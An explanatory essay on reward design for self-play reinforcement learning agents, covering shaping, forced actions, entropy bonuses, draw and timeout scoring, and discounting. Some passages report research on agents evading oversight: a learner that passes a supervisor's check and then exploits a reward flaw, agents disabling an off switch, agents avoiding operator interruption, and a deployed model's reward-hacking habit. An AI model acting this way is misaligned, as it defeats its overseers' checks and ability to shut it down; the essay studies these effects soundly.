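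The habit was rare but did not disappear in later models. In the conversations Williams and colleagues examined, it occurred in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2 and 35.2 from GPT-5.4.

Williams and colleagues also tested a way to find such faults before release. They took the openings of real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and ran an automated audit on the replies. The audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but it was much less reliable at predicting how often it would occur. For GPT-5.4, it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, about one twentieth of the actual rate. They attribute most of the error to differences between the test setup and the real product.

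### Tests for a distorted objective

A designer can look for a distorted reward by plotting the win rate beside the training reward. The OpenAI Five team found a mismatch between the two by accident. While investigating a failed change to the network, a team member set 128 of its learned numbers to zero. The altered agent won about 55% of its games against the unaltered one, but its shaped reward stayed about the same. The designers believe training had missed the improvement because the reward barely changed. Changing the same numbers in random directions always made the agent worse, and the designers could not explain why zero was special.

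The shaped reward did not reflect a real difference in strength, so it did not push training towards the stronger agent. This is a milder fault than that of the wrestlers' reward, which appears to have favoured the weaker agent.

In a second incident, an item called the Divine Rapier caused both the reward and the skill rating to fall for a new agent that the designers were training from scratch. When they banned the item, the rating kept improving. An agent that farms a bonus should show a rising reward and a falling or flat win rate, so a fall in both points to a problem with learning. The designers suspect that the item made rewards too unpredictable, because a hero who dies drops it and an enemy can pick it up.

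In self-play, the win rate has to be measured against opponents that don't change. OpenAI Five's designers used a pool of 83 reference agents, ranging from one that moved at random to the version that beat the world champions. An agent that had stopped fighting its own copies would win less often against this pool. But most of the 83 came from the system's training and had learned from the same shaped reward, so they could share its weaknesses.

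Games against the public were a more independent check. OpenAI Five lost 42 of 7,257 games, although its wins include 3,140 that the human teams abandoned.

Opponents whose shaping reward faded out early, like the winners of Bansal and colleagues' 800-game comparisons, are a more direct test of the reward, because they finish training with a reward for the result alone. But a loss to such an opponent does not prove that the reward is at fault, because Bansal and colleagues found that agents trained for a long time could become good against familiar opponents and fail against those from other training runs. The designer should therefore use opponents from several separate runs and check how agents whose shaping reward faded out fare against unfamiliar opponents. If those agents lose just as often as the one being tested, the bonus is probably not the cause.

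Removing one reward at a time can show which one causes a problem. The outcome-only version of OpenAI Five could not show this because it dropped all the shaping rewards together. The designers separately tested the penalty for being in the wrong part of the map and found that it had provided little benefit. Each such test requires another training run, and OpenAI Five's designers ran theirs at a small scale and only for the early part of training. A reward that seems harmless early in training may still distort the play of a stronger agent, which is better at finding ways to exploit it.

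An agent can win every game even when its reward is distorted. For example, it may put off a certain win that is one move away to collect more bonuses. Average game length can reveal such delays, as it revealed the defensive style in Blade & Soul, but it also depends on how well the opponent resists. A more precise test is to start the agent in positions where it can win in one or two moves and count how many moves it takes.

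The designer should give the same positions to an agent that finished its training on the result alone. Without discounting, that agent also has no reason to win quickly, so slow wins alone are not a sign of farming. But if that agent usually wins in two moves and the agent with the bonus takes forty, making harmless attacks along the way, the bonus is probably the cause.

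## What happens when an agent is forced to act?

A designer can also force a passive agent to act, which can mean three things. A ban removes an action, such as passing, from the game. An override leaves the action in the game but replaces some of the agent's choices during training. A role penalty leaves every choice to the agent but lowers its reward if it abandons an assigned role.

### Banning the option to wait

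Suppose a player can hold a draw by waiting, while every other move loses. If a draw is worth 0 and a loss −1, the position is worth 0. If the designer bans waiting, the position's value falls to −1, and the agent cannot learn to hold the draw however long it trains.

The error spreads to earlier positions. Suppose that one move earlier the player could either enter this position or take a gamble that wins three times in ten and otherwise loses. The gamble is worth −0.4, so in the real game the player should take the draw. Under the ban, entering the position means a certain loss, so the agent learns to gamble instead. It then loses 0.4 points on average each time it faces this choice in the real game. Its opponent learns to count the drawn position as a win, and would choose it even over a line that won 80% of the time and drew the rest.

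Chess has such a ban in its rules, and sometimes a player loses only because they have to move. Suppose White has a king on d6 and a pawn on c7, the black king is on c8, and it is Black's turn. The only legal move is to b7. The white king then goes to d7, and the pawn becomes a queen. If Black could pass, its king could keep blocking the pawn and draw. Even the basic checkmate with king and rook against a lone king depends on the duty to move, so an agent that trained with passing allowed would misjudge that ending.

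Banning a move in training is therefore safe if the game the agent will finally play also bans it. Straka and colleagues block only moves that the rules of Generals.io forbid, such as marching into a mountain, and always let the agent pass. OpenAI Five's designers likewise used simple filters to hide actions that were unavailable at that moment, such as those with no valid target nearby.

A ban is also harmless if good players never use the banned action. Good fencers in the invented fencing game never wait, so banning waiting would not hurt them. The designer would also have to ban recovering while steady, because that is another way to wait. Beginners would then have to lunge, which would give them practice at recovering.

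But the designer has to know in advance that good players never wait. In chess, having the move is usually an advantage, and positions where having to move loses are rare while many pieces remain. A designer who looked only at the early game could easily conclude that passing is never useful.

### Overriding the agent's choices

With an override, the agent picks one action and the training program carries out another. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that a ban can work this way too. The program discards the forbidden actions and scales up the probabilities of the rest:

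probability of carrying out *a* = π(*a*|*s*)/Z if *a* is allowed, and 0 otherwise,

where Z is the total probability that the policy gave to allowed actions. If a fencer's policy is to wait 80% of the time, lunge 15% and recover 5%, a ban on waiting makes it lunge 75% of the time and recover 25%. The policy underneath may still favour waiting. Whether training changes that depends on the learning algorithm.

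Sutton and Barto's textbook shows the difference with an agent that must get from one end of a cliff to a goal at the other. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. To make it explore, the program replaces its choice with a random move one time in ten. There are four possible moves, so each step along the edge carries a 2.5% chance of a fall, for an average loss of 2.5 points per step.

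Q-learning and Sarsa learn different routes. Q-learning updates its estimates from the best next action, even if the agent takes another, so it learns the short path along the edge and sometimes falls off. Sarsa uses the action the agent takes next, even if it is random, so its estimates reflect the danger of walking near the edge. It learns a longer, safer path and earns more during training. If the random moves gradually stop, both algorithms end up with the short path.

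Sarsa is on-policy, because it learns the value of the behaviour it is following, while Q-learning is off-policy, because it can learn about the best behaviour while following another. This difference matters when a trainer forces attacks. Suppose a player must wait ten turns to hold a draw, any other move loses, and the trainer replaces one choice in five with an attack. The player survives all ten turns only 11% of the time, so Sarsa values the position at about −0.89, and an agent trained with it will choose a gamble worth −0.4 instead. Q-learning values the position at 0 because its estimate ignores the forced attacks. Sarsa's estimate is correct only while the overrides continue.

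### Which learners are unaffected?

Orseau and Armstrong studied this question in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) because human operators sometimes have to interrupt a robot. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. Trying to fetch a box therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot has a reason to stay indoors, although the designer wanted it to fetch boxes.

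"Safely Interruptible Agents" calls a learner safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. The paper proves that Q-learning has this property and Sarsa does not. In its counterexample, an agent with γ = 0.5 can earn 0.9 per step forever, for a discounted total of 1.8. It can also earn 1 per step, for a total of 2, by passing through a state where the operator may force it to take an action worth nothing. If the operator does so at least half the time, the second option is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa includes the interruptions in its value estimates, so it learns to take the 0.9 per step.

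A small change to Sarsa fixes this. After an interruption, the algorithm updates its estimate with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action the operator imposed.

The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every state. An operator who always interrupts in the same situation would prevent that, so the probability of interruption can approach 1 only slowly. The proofs for Q-learning and the altered Sarsa also assume a finite task in which the agent can always get back to any state.

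Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly. Many self-play agents, including OpenAI Five and the Generals.io agent, learn with such a method. Their training evaluates each move by what happened afterwards, including any later forced moves, so they would presumably learn to avoid positions where a forced move is harmful, as Sarsa agents do.

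Langlois and Everitt show that whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy does not by itself determine how it responds to forced actions. They tested the ordinary version of Sarsa, which they call Empirical Sarsa, and the altered version, which they call Virtual Sarsa. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, but it learns the same policy as Q-learning, which is off-policy. They also tested an evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and favours those with the highest total reward.

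In their main experiment, an agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and can either complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in its reward. Honest work earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in the real task, and exploiting the flaw earns one point more in each. When the agent picks the real task, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, which costs the agent 3 points. All 100 training runs of each algorithm gave the same result:

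| Algorithm | Task chosen | Behaviour in the simulation | Behaviour in the real task | Reward for the chosen task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | real | exploits | tries to exploit, and is stopped | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulated | exploits | tries to exploit, and is stopped | 1 |
| Evolution strategy | real | works honestly | exploits | 3 |

Empirical Sarsa accounts for future overrides but not for any override of the current action. It therefore avoids the supervised task without learning to behave well in it. The evolution strategy found the highest-reward policy, which passes the check and then exploits the flaw. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low reward, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

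A passive agent could game a rule that forces it to act in the same way. If a fencer must lunge after every two waits in a row, a learner that fully accounts for the rule could avoid lunging by waiting once, recovering while already steady, and waiting again.

Being unaffected by overrides has a drawback. In another of Langlois and Everitt's tests, an agent heading for a goal can drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves then become random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky because they treated the random moves as overrides and ignored them. The other two algorithms avoided it. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did better in a test with an off switch, which they left alone and the other two disabled.

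The designer can often choose between these outcomes by deciding which action to record. If the training data contain the action that was carried out, Q-learning ignores the override. If they contain the action the agent chose, Q-learning treats the override as part of the environment and adapts to it. A designer who forces attacks only to give the agent practice should therefore record the attacks rather than the actions the agent chose.

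These results concern a single learner. In self-play, if the trainer overrides both players, each faces an opponent that makes forced moves, and even Q-learning will adapt to them. In the fencing game, a beginner's lunge is worth −0.25 to the beginner and therefore +0.25 to its opponent. Forcing both beginners to lunge now and then gives them practice at recovering, but it also rewards each of them for waiting until the other has to lunge. The trainer can avoid this by overriding only the player that is learning.

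### Paying for varied behaviour

A gentler way to keep an agent trying different actions is an entropy bonus. The entropy of a policy in a given state is

H = −Σ π(*a*) ln π(*a*),

summed over the actions. It is 0 if the agent always picks the same action, and highest if all actions are equally likely. The agent then maximises its expected reward plus αH, where the weight α sets the size of the bonus.

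Suppose there are two actions, worth 1 and 0, and the agent picks the better one with probability *p*. Setting the derivative of *p* + αH to zero gives

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = 1/α, so *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−1/α)).

With α = 0.5, the best policy picks the better action only 88% of the time. It earns 0.88 from its actions and 0.18 from the bonus, for a total of 1.06, while always picking the better action would earn 1. With α = 0.1, the best policy picks the better action more than 99.99% of the time.

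The bonus therefore makes the best policy slightly worse at the game, and this matters more when several moves in a row have to be right. An agent that finds the only safe move 88% of the time will find ten in a row 28% of the time. The effect is also larger when less is at stake. With α = 0.1 and two actions whose values differ by 0.1 instead of 1, the agent picks the better one only 73% of the time.

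In return, the agent does not give up on an action too early. A beginner's lunge is worth about −0.25, and the other two moves are worth 0. With α = 0.1, the beginner would still lunge on about 4% of its turns, or nearly once in a twenty-turn game, so it would get some practice at recovering. With α = 0.01, it would almost never lunge.

Designers therefore usually start with a larger weight and reduce it. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that a weight of 0.01 worked best in small experiments on early training. The agent explored too little with a smaller weight and acted too randomly with a larger one. Removing the bonus slowed learning but did not stop it. While training a second agent from scratch, the designers lowered the weight from 0.01 to 0.001 after about 33 days, by which point the agent was already close to its final strength.

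Straka and colleagues started at 0.05 and set the weight at training iteration *t* to

α = 0.05 × (*t* + 1)^(−0.2), but never below 0.001.

The entropy weight falls quickly at first and then slowly, and is still about 0.006 after 39,000 iterations. These weights are not directly comparable with those in the two-action example, because the training algorithm rescales its estimates of how good each move is. Straka and colleagues also compared three combinations of schedules for the entropy weight and the learning rate, and the agents were about equally strong. This suggests that the exact schedule matters little, but the evidence is limited because they ran each combination only once.

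In self-play, both players receive the bonus. Each player's best response is then to choose each action with probability proportional to e^(value/α), which favours better actions without always choosing them. Two policies that respond to each other this way form a quantal response equilibrium, which economists use to describe players who make mistakes, but make serious ones less often than minor ones. In rock-paper-scissors, this equilibrium is the same as the Nash equilibrium, because playing all three moves equally often also earns the largest bonus. In most games the two equilibria differ, but the difference vanishes as α approaches zero.

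The bonus is especially useful in self-play because the agent is its own opponent. If its policy narrows to a few strategies, it also stops facing any others. Straka and colleagues say they included the bonus for this reason.

### Keeping heroes in their lanes

OpenAI Five's designers used a role penalty to keep heroes in their assigned lanes. Lanes are the three paths that connect the two bases in Dota 2, where most fighting between the teams takes place. At one stage of training, all five heroes tended to stay together in one lane and fight whoever came along. This earned more reward in the short term but gave up the resources in the other lanes. The designers regarded it as a local optimum, so they began assigning each hero at random to one or more lanes in every training game. A hero lost 0.15 points for each second it spent in the wrong lane.

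Before the adjustments for sharing and game time, the penalty for seven seconds in the wrong lane was slightly larger than that for dying, and 34 seconds' penalty slightly exceeded the 5 points for winning the game. A hero could still leave its lane, but the penalty was the same whether or not it had a good reason. Destroying one of the enemy's outermost towers earned each hero 2.25 points. If a hero had to spend more than 15 seconds in the wrong lane to make that possible, the penalty outweighed its share of the reward, even if the tower was worth destroying.

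The penalty was a plausible remedy for a real problem, but when the designers later tested it, they found little benefit and concluded that it may not have been necessary.

The designers used a different approach for Roshan, a powerful creature that early agents could not beat. An agent that always lost to Roshan would learn to avoid it, and would not try again even once it was strong enough to win. The designers therefore set Roshan's health at random in each training game, between zero and its full value. Weak agents could sometimes win the fight, so they had a reason to keep trying, and the designers did not have to force them to attack or add a bonus for attacking.

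### Why agents may never use a new action

An agent may not learn to use an action just because it is available. OpenAI Five's designers first scripted many of the agent's decisions, then gradually let the agent make those decisions itself. They report that it sometimes quickly learned never to take a new action, and so never discovered the few situations in which the action helped. It could then also fail to learn other parts of the game that depended on using the action well.

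The cause resembles the beginner's trouble with lunging. Suppose a new action gains 0.5 in one situation out of twenty and loses 0.1 in the rest. An agent that hasn't yet learned to tell the situations apart loses 0.07 on average each time it tries the action, so training makes the action rarer, and the agent stops trying it before it can learn when to use it. The risk is greater late in training if the designer has already reduced the entropy bonus.

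Adding a new action to every game at once can also damage skills the agent already has. In Dota 2, a script originally controlled Buyback, an action a dead hero can sometimes use. When the designers gave the agent control of it, the agent at first used it worse than the script had. Every player in the training games was now misusing Buyback, so the agent began to adapt its whole strategy to such games, and its overall skill dropped significantly.

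The designers introduced the new action in a small share of training games and slowly raised that share to 100%. If the agent's skill fell along the way, they went back and raised the share more slowly. They never let the agent make some decisions, such as which items to buy, and scripts still controlled these when OpenAI Five beat the world champions.

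## How should timeouts and draws be scored?

A designer can change the score an agent gets when time runs out with no winner, instead of forcing the agent to attack. That score determines which player gains from delay and will therefore stall.

### Who gains from the clock?

If a timeout counts as a draw, the player who is behind stalls, because a draw is better than a loss. Ataraxos, the superhuman Stratego agent, trained with a score of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* reports that players noticed Ataraxos stalls and pesters its opponent more than humans do when it is behind. Some consider this rude, but it is good play under these scores, since turning a loss into a draw gains a full point.

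If a timeout counts as a win for whoever leads on points or health, the leader stalls and the player who is behind has to attack, because waiting means losing. The defensive agent in Blade & Soul is a likely example of this stalling. Nearly all its duels ran out of time, yet it won most of its games against the baseline, so most of its timeouts must have counted as a win for one side.

A rule can also favour one side from the start. In You Shall Not Pass, another game designed by Bansal and colleagues, a runner tries to get past a blocker. If time runs out, the runner loses 1,000 points, so delaying never helps it. The blocker gains 1,000 if it is standing and 0 if it is on the ground. In chess, an "Armageddon" tie-break gives White more thinking time but counts a draw as a win for Black. White therefore has to play for a win, and the game is still zero-sum.

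Players can also stall in the hope of a mistake. DeepNash, the Stratego agent in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, chose its moves partly at random, and its trained policy gave obvious blunders a small probability. An opponent who knew this could avoid battles and wait for a blunder. A policy with a 0.1% chance of blundering on each move has a 63% chance of blundering at least once in 1,000 moves. Changing the score for a draw would not have helped, but the designers fixed the problem by dropping moves with a probability below 3%.

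### When is an attack worth the risk?

Suppose a player can either wait for a certain draw, worth *d*, or make an attack that wins with probability *p* and otherwise loses. With 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the attack is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1. Attacking is therefore better when

*p* > (1 + *d*)/2.

| Score for a draw, *d* | Attack if the chance of winning exceeds | Average result of an attack at this threshold |
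|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| −1/3 | 33% | −0.33 |
| −0.5 | 25% | −0.5 |
| −1 | 0% | −1 |

Football leagues use the scoring in the second row. They give three points for a win, one for a draw and none for a loss, which is *d* = −1/3 on this scale. The human champion who played Ataraxos earned $100 for each win and $50 for each draw, which is *d* = 0.

If waiting is risky, its average value replaces *d*. For example, if draws are worth 0 and waiting leads to a draw 80% of the time and a loss 20% of the time, waiting is worth −0.2 and the threshold falls to 40%. When timeouts go to the leader, waiting is worth 1 to the leader, so no risky attack is worth making. Waiting is worth −1 to the other player, who should try any attack that might work.

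A draw penalty can get beginners to act. In the invented fencing game, beginners stop lunging because they win only one in three of the lunges that settle the game. If a draw scores less than −1/3 instead of 0, lunging becomes the better choice, and beginners get practice at recovering. Once they recover reliably, lunging is worthwhile even without the penalty.

Penalizing draws also teaches the agent to make bad attacks. With *d* = −0.5, an agent prefers a gamble that wins 30% of the time and otherwise loses to a safe draw, because the gamble is worth −0.4 on average in training. If the final competition scores draws as 0, the agent loses an average of 0.4 points each time it makes this choice. The last column of the table shows the most it can lose this way. A patient opponent can exploit such an agent by holding its position and waiting for a reckless attack.

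At *d* = −1, a draw scores the same as a loss. A player who can no longer win gains nothing by getting a draw, so the agent doesn't learn to defend difficult positions.

A draw penalty also means the game is no longer zero-sum. At *d* = −0.5, the players' scores add up to −1 after a draw but 0 after a win for either side. Both players would therefore rather toss a coin for the win, which is worth 0 on average to each, than accept a draw. An equilibrium of this game may be a poor strategy in the original one. If the final competition penalises draws, as a football league does, training with the same penalty is correct, but otherwise the penalty changes the objective.

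### What designers have chosen

Bansal and colleagues treat a draw as a loss in sumo and in a race where each agent tries to reach a line behind its opponent.

In *CompetEvo*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained simulated animals whose bodies change along with their tactics. Their sumo game gives 2,000 points for a win, −2,000 for a loss and −1,000 to each side for a draw. They say that without the draw penalty, agents "might not learn aggressive behaviors".

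*HARL-A* (Peterson, Allred and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit for training teams of simulated robots against one another. In its sumo game, a team earns κ points if an opponent leaves the ring and loses κ if one of its own robots does. According to the paper, the formula prevents reward on draws, and both teams do get 0 if they leave at the same moment. But if the match times out, each team loses κ, the same penalty as for a defeat.

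Straka and colleagues stop games of Generals.io at 2,048 turns, give both players 0, and count these games as draws when they evaluate agents.

The table compares these choices, leaving out discounting.

| | Win or loss | Score for each side at a timeout | Attack if the chance of winning exceeds | What a losing player gains by lasting until the timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues, sumo | ±1,000 | −1,000 | 0% | nothing |
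| Huang and colleagues, sumo | ±2,000 | −1,000 | 25% | 1,000 |
| Peterson and colleagues, sumo | ±κ | −κ | 0% | nothing |
| Straka and colleagues, Generals.io | ±1 | 0 | 50% | 1 |

In the first game, a losing wrestler should try anything that might win. Discounting weakens this incentive when the timeout is far off, so a wrestler with 500 steps left needed a 46% chance of success to justify an attempt, even when only the result counted. With 100 steps left, the threshold is about 20%.

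In Peterson and colleagues' game, a robot that is being pushed out gains its team κ, the score for a tie, if it pulls its opponent over the edge at the same moment. Their four-legged robots learned to drag wheeled rovers out of the ring. Dragging an opponent out can also win a bout outright, so the tie score may not have influenced this behavior.

A losing player in Generals.io has the most to gain by lasting until the timeout, but it would have to survive almost three times as long as the average self-play game. This is difficult because early advantages tend to grow. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 ranked games from the public ladder, all of which ended in a capture or a resignation. Their agent reached first place without a draw penalty, so a penalty isn't always necessary. The four projects differ in many ways besides how they score draws, so their results do not show which score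 works best.

Another option is to choose games that seldom end in draws. *GameSmith* gives both players 0 for a draw, but before training it discards any computer-generated game in which fewer than a quarter of trial matches between two simple programs produce a winner. On the remaining games, the draw rate stayed between 3% and 15% throughout training.

### When the training program stops the game

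A game terminates when it ends under its own rules. It is truncated when the training program stops it early, for instance to give the agent a fresh starting position. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows that confusing the two can distort what an agent learns.

Many learning algorithms update their estimates after every move. If a move earns reward *r* and leads to state *s′*, the algorithm shifts its estimate for the previous state towards

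- *r*, if the game terminated
- *r* + γV(*s′*) otherwise, where V(*s′*) is its estimate of the value of the new state.

Pardo and colleagues' point is that truncation belongs under the second rule.

Suppose a player reaches a position worth 0.8, and the training program stops the game there. If the program records this as the end of the game with a reward of 0, the player learns that the position is worth nothing. If the program stops only a quarter of the games there, the estimate settles at about 0.6. With the second rule and γ = 1, the player receives the full 0.8, as if the game had continued.

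The same mistake benefits the opponent, whose position is worth −0.8 but counts as 0. The opponent learns that it can escape a probable loss by stalling until the program stops the game, because reaching a limit that the designer added only for convenience now results in a draw.

Pardo and colleagues tested the second rule on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They stopped each training episode after 200 steps but counted the estimated value of continuing. After training, the robot could hop for at least a million steps. Algorithms that treated the time limit as a real ending performed much worse when they had to keep going.

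Even without a time limit, a training program often has to divide a game into parts. Straka and colleagues collect 512 turns at a time, which is fewer than an average self-play game takes. At the end of each batch, the algorithm needs an estimate of how the unfinished games will turn out, because most of them will still produce a winner.

The second rule works only if the estimates are reasonably accurate. If no training game ever reaches a real ending, the algorithm bases its estimates only on other estimates. With γ = 1, a wrong value of 0.8 can then persist because each update reproduces it. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting positions so that the agent explores enough of the task. Starting some games close to a win also makes real endings more common. Straka and colleagues did this by placing the bases near each other.

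### When the time limit is a real rule

If the game's rules include a time limit, reaching it is a termination, and the agent needs to know how much time is left. The best move in a position can be different with one turn left than with fifty, but an agent that can't see the clock has to use the same policy in both cases.

Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a driver stuck in a queue of cars. At each step, waiting moves the car forward half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but causes a crash 10% of the time. The driver gets a reward only for reaching the exit before time runs out.

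Suppose the exit is one place ahead. With one step left, the driver should overtake, which succeeds 80% of the time, compared with 50% for waiting. With two steps left, the driver should wait first, then overtake if necessary, which succeeds 90% of the time. Overtaking at once, and trying again if the car neither advances nor crashes, succeeds 88% of the time. The best move therefore depends on the time left, even though the road looks the same. In Pardo and colleagues' experiment, an agent whose input included the time left learned to adjust its risks in this way, while agents without that input learned various worse strategies.

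In another of their tasks, the agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump into a trap. Jumping earns 1 point, but the agent loses 1 point for every later step in the trap. The best policy is to jump on the last step, so that no penalty follows. An agent that can't see how much time is left does best never to jump, provided there is more than one step. Similarly, an attack that leaves the attacker exposed is safe on the last turn, because the opponent has no time to respond.

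Showing the agent a clock can be harmful if the time limit exists only in training. When Hopper could see a 300-step limit and the algorithm treated it as the real end, the robot learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which gained some distance but would have made it fall if the run had continued. A game agent could also learn last-minute attacks that fail when the real game continues past the limit.

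Bansal and colleagues' wrestlers see how much time remains, which is appropriate because their bouts have a time limit. Straka and colleagues' agent sees the turn number, so in principle it could learn to hold out until turn 2,048. It would get little practice at this, though, because Generals.io games rarely last anywhere near that long.

### Rules against endless play

Many board games have rules that prevent endless play. In chess, a player can claim a draw if the same position occurs three times, or if each side makes fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. On the website where Ataraxos played the human champion, a Stratego game ends in a draw after 200 moves without a battle.

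These limits work because only an irreversible event resets the count. A Stratego battle removes at least one of the 80 pieces, so a game under the 200-move rule can't last more than about 16,000 moves. If a harmless attack could reset the count, an agent that earned a bonus for attacking could keep the game going forever.

Repetition rules differ in which player they help. In chess, repetition leads to a draw, so a losing player may try to bring it about. Competitive Stratego instead forbids the repeated move. A piece may not cross the same boundary between two squares on more than three of its owner's turns in a row. The rules also limit chasing an enemy piece through positions that have already occurred during the chase, so the chaser has to try something else and the defender does not get an automatic draw.

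DeepNash's designers trained it with automatic draws after 2,000 moves in total or 200 without an attack, and the network could see how close the game was to each limit. For matches, besides restricting the repeated threats that had cost DeepNash some wins, they made the second limit appear closer than it was. If *r* is the fraction of the 200 moves already used, they showed the network

*r′* = 1 − (1 − *r*)².

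After 100 moves without an attack, the network's clock input was 0.75 instead of 0.5, as if 150 moves had passed. This encouraged the agent to act sooner without changing its reward or requiring more training. The method works only if the agent has learned to use the clock.

During training, Ataraxos's designers declared a draw after 100 moves without a battle, although the limit in real matches was 200. This produced a stronger agent than training with the 200-move limit. They suggest that the shorter limit improved the training games by "discouraging dawdling".

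Ataraxos also receives the clock as a fraction. After 100 quiet moves in a real match, its input is 0.5, which in training meant that 50 moves remained. But 100 remain in the match, so Ataraxos, like DeepNash, acts as if it has less time than it does.

Unlike a draw penalty, a shorter limit keeps the game zero-sum and does not make a draw worse than 0. But it can still distort play, because a winning plan that needs 150 quiet moves would count as a draw in training, and a losing player has to hold out for only half as long. In Stratego, the benefits evidently outweighed these drawbacks, but they might not in a game where good plans take longer.

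## What do discounting and step costs do to stalling?

Ataraxos's designers discouraged stalling with a shorter move limit. Discounting or a step cost can also discourage it, by making a late win worth less than an early one. But discounting also gives a losing player a reason to delay, and a step cost can give it a reason to lose on purpose.

### Who controls the pace?

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a win 50 steps away is worth 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.605, and a win 200 steps away is worth 0.134. A player who can choose between them gains 0.471 by taking the earlier win.

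Discounting shrinks a loss in the same way. Losing after 50 steps is worth −0.605 and losing after 200 steps −0.134, so the losing player gains 0.471 by delaying the loss that long. If both players have the same γ, the game stays zero-sum, so any change in its length that helps one player hurts the other.

Whether discounting shortens games depends on which player controls the pace. A player one move from victory can end the game immediately, and without a bonus for delay, any γ below 1 makes that the best choice. In Stratego, a player who is behind can often avoid battles, and discounting gives it a reason to, because each extra move it survives shrinks the penalty for losing.

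Discounting can make a losing player turn down a real chance of winning. Suppose a player will certainly lose in 200 steps if it waits, but could attack now with a 40% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing at once. The attack is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and waiting is worth −0.134, so the player waits. It would attack only if its chance of winning were above about 43%. Without discounting, waiting would be worth −1, and any attack with some chance of success would be better.

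### Trading safety for speed

Discounting also affects players who are ahead. Suppose a player can choose between a quick plan that wins 70% of the time after 10 steps and a careful plan that wins 90% of the time after 100 steps. With either plan, the player loses the rest of the time. At γ = 0.99, the quick plan is worth (0.7 − 0.3) × 0.99¹⁰ = 0.362 and the careful one is worth (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.293. The agent should therefore take the quick plan, even though it loses three times as often. At γ = 0.999, the careful plan is better, by 0.724 to 0.396.

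| Discount factor γ | Horizon, 1/(1 − γ) | Quick plan | Careful plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.362 | 0.293 |
| 0.995 | 200 steps | 0.380 | 0.485 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.396 | 0.724 |
| 1 | no limit | 0.400 | 0.800 |

Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a player who is behind prefers a plan that wins 10% of the time and lasts 100 steps to one that wins 30% of the time and lasts 10. The same figures with the signs reversed apply to a player who is ahead, who prefers a 70% chance of winning in 10 steps to a 90% chance in 100. Both preferences switch when γ rises above about 0.992.

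With discounting, even a player with a certain win will take risks to save time. At γ = 0.99, it should accept up to a 4.8% chance of losing in order to win ten steps sooner, but at γ = 0.999 it should accept at most 0.5%.

### Comparing the horizon with the length of the game

Designers often call 1/(1 − γ) the agent's horizon. It is the sum of the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on over an endless game. A reward one horizon away keeps about 37% of its value, and a reward five horizons away keeps less than 1%. For a win at the end of the game to be worth 90% of its full value at the first step, the horizon has to be nearly ten times the game's length.

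Many agents have much shorter horizons than that. Oh and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in Blade & Soul, which gives a horizon of 200 steps, or 20 seconds. An average duel lasted 1,200 steps, so the reward of 10 for winning was worth only about 0.02 at the start. The true figure was probably somewhat higher, because the training data excluded steps on which an agent had no skill available.

With such a short horizon, an agent's opening moves depend mostly on intermediate rewards, such as those for health in Blade & Soul. If those rewards encourage the wrong behaviour, the reward for winning is too distant to correct it. An agent without intermediate rewards needs a longer horizon. With OpenAI Five's usual three-minute horizon, a win at the end of a 45-minute game is worth, at the start, less than a millionth of its full value. With the one-hour horizon of the outcome-only run, it is worth about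 47% of its full value.

Raising γ to lengthen the horizon gives the agent less incentive to take risks to win sooner, but it also means a delayed win loses less value, so a smaller repeatable bonus is enough to outweigh the win. Any potential-based shaping also has to use the new γ.

Discounting also creates less urgency when the win is further away. At γ = 0.99, a ten-step delay lowers the discounted return by 0.096 when the player could win now, but by only 0.005 when the win is 300 steps away. So discounting mainly speeds up the last moves of a won game and does little to speed up a long plan.

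### When losing at once is the better choice

A step cost creates the same urgency throughout the game. Suppose each step costs *c*, the game will last another *T* steps, and the player wins with probability *p* and otherwise loses. Without discounting, playing on returns

2*p* − 1 − *cT*.

If the player can lose immediately, for example by stepping out of a sumo ring, it gets −1 and pays no further step costs. Losing at once is therefore better when

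*p* < *cT*/2.

With a step cost of *c* = 0.004 and 100 steps to go, a player should give up if its chance of winning is below 20%. With 250 steps to go, the threshold is 50%, and with 500, even a player who is certain to win gains nothing by playing on.

A smaller step cost lowers the threshold but never removes it. If the remaining step costs add up to 0.02, a player with less than a 1% chance of winning still does better to lose at once, though this may not matter much in practice. A larger step cost could do more harm in self-play, because an opponent that gives up whenever it falls behind gives the agent no practice at finishing a game against resistance.

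If the step cost applies to both players, the game is no longer zero-sum. In an even match with 100 steps to go and *c* = 0.004, each player's expected return is −0.4. If they settled the match at once by a coin toss, it would be 0. Both players therefore gain from a shorter game, even if they play it recklessly. Subtracting the opponent's reward from the agent's own makes the game zero-sum again, but it also cancels the step cost, which is the same for both players on every step.

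### The wolf that ran into a rock

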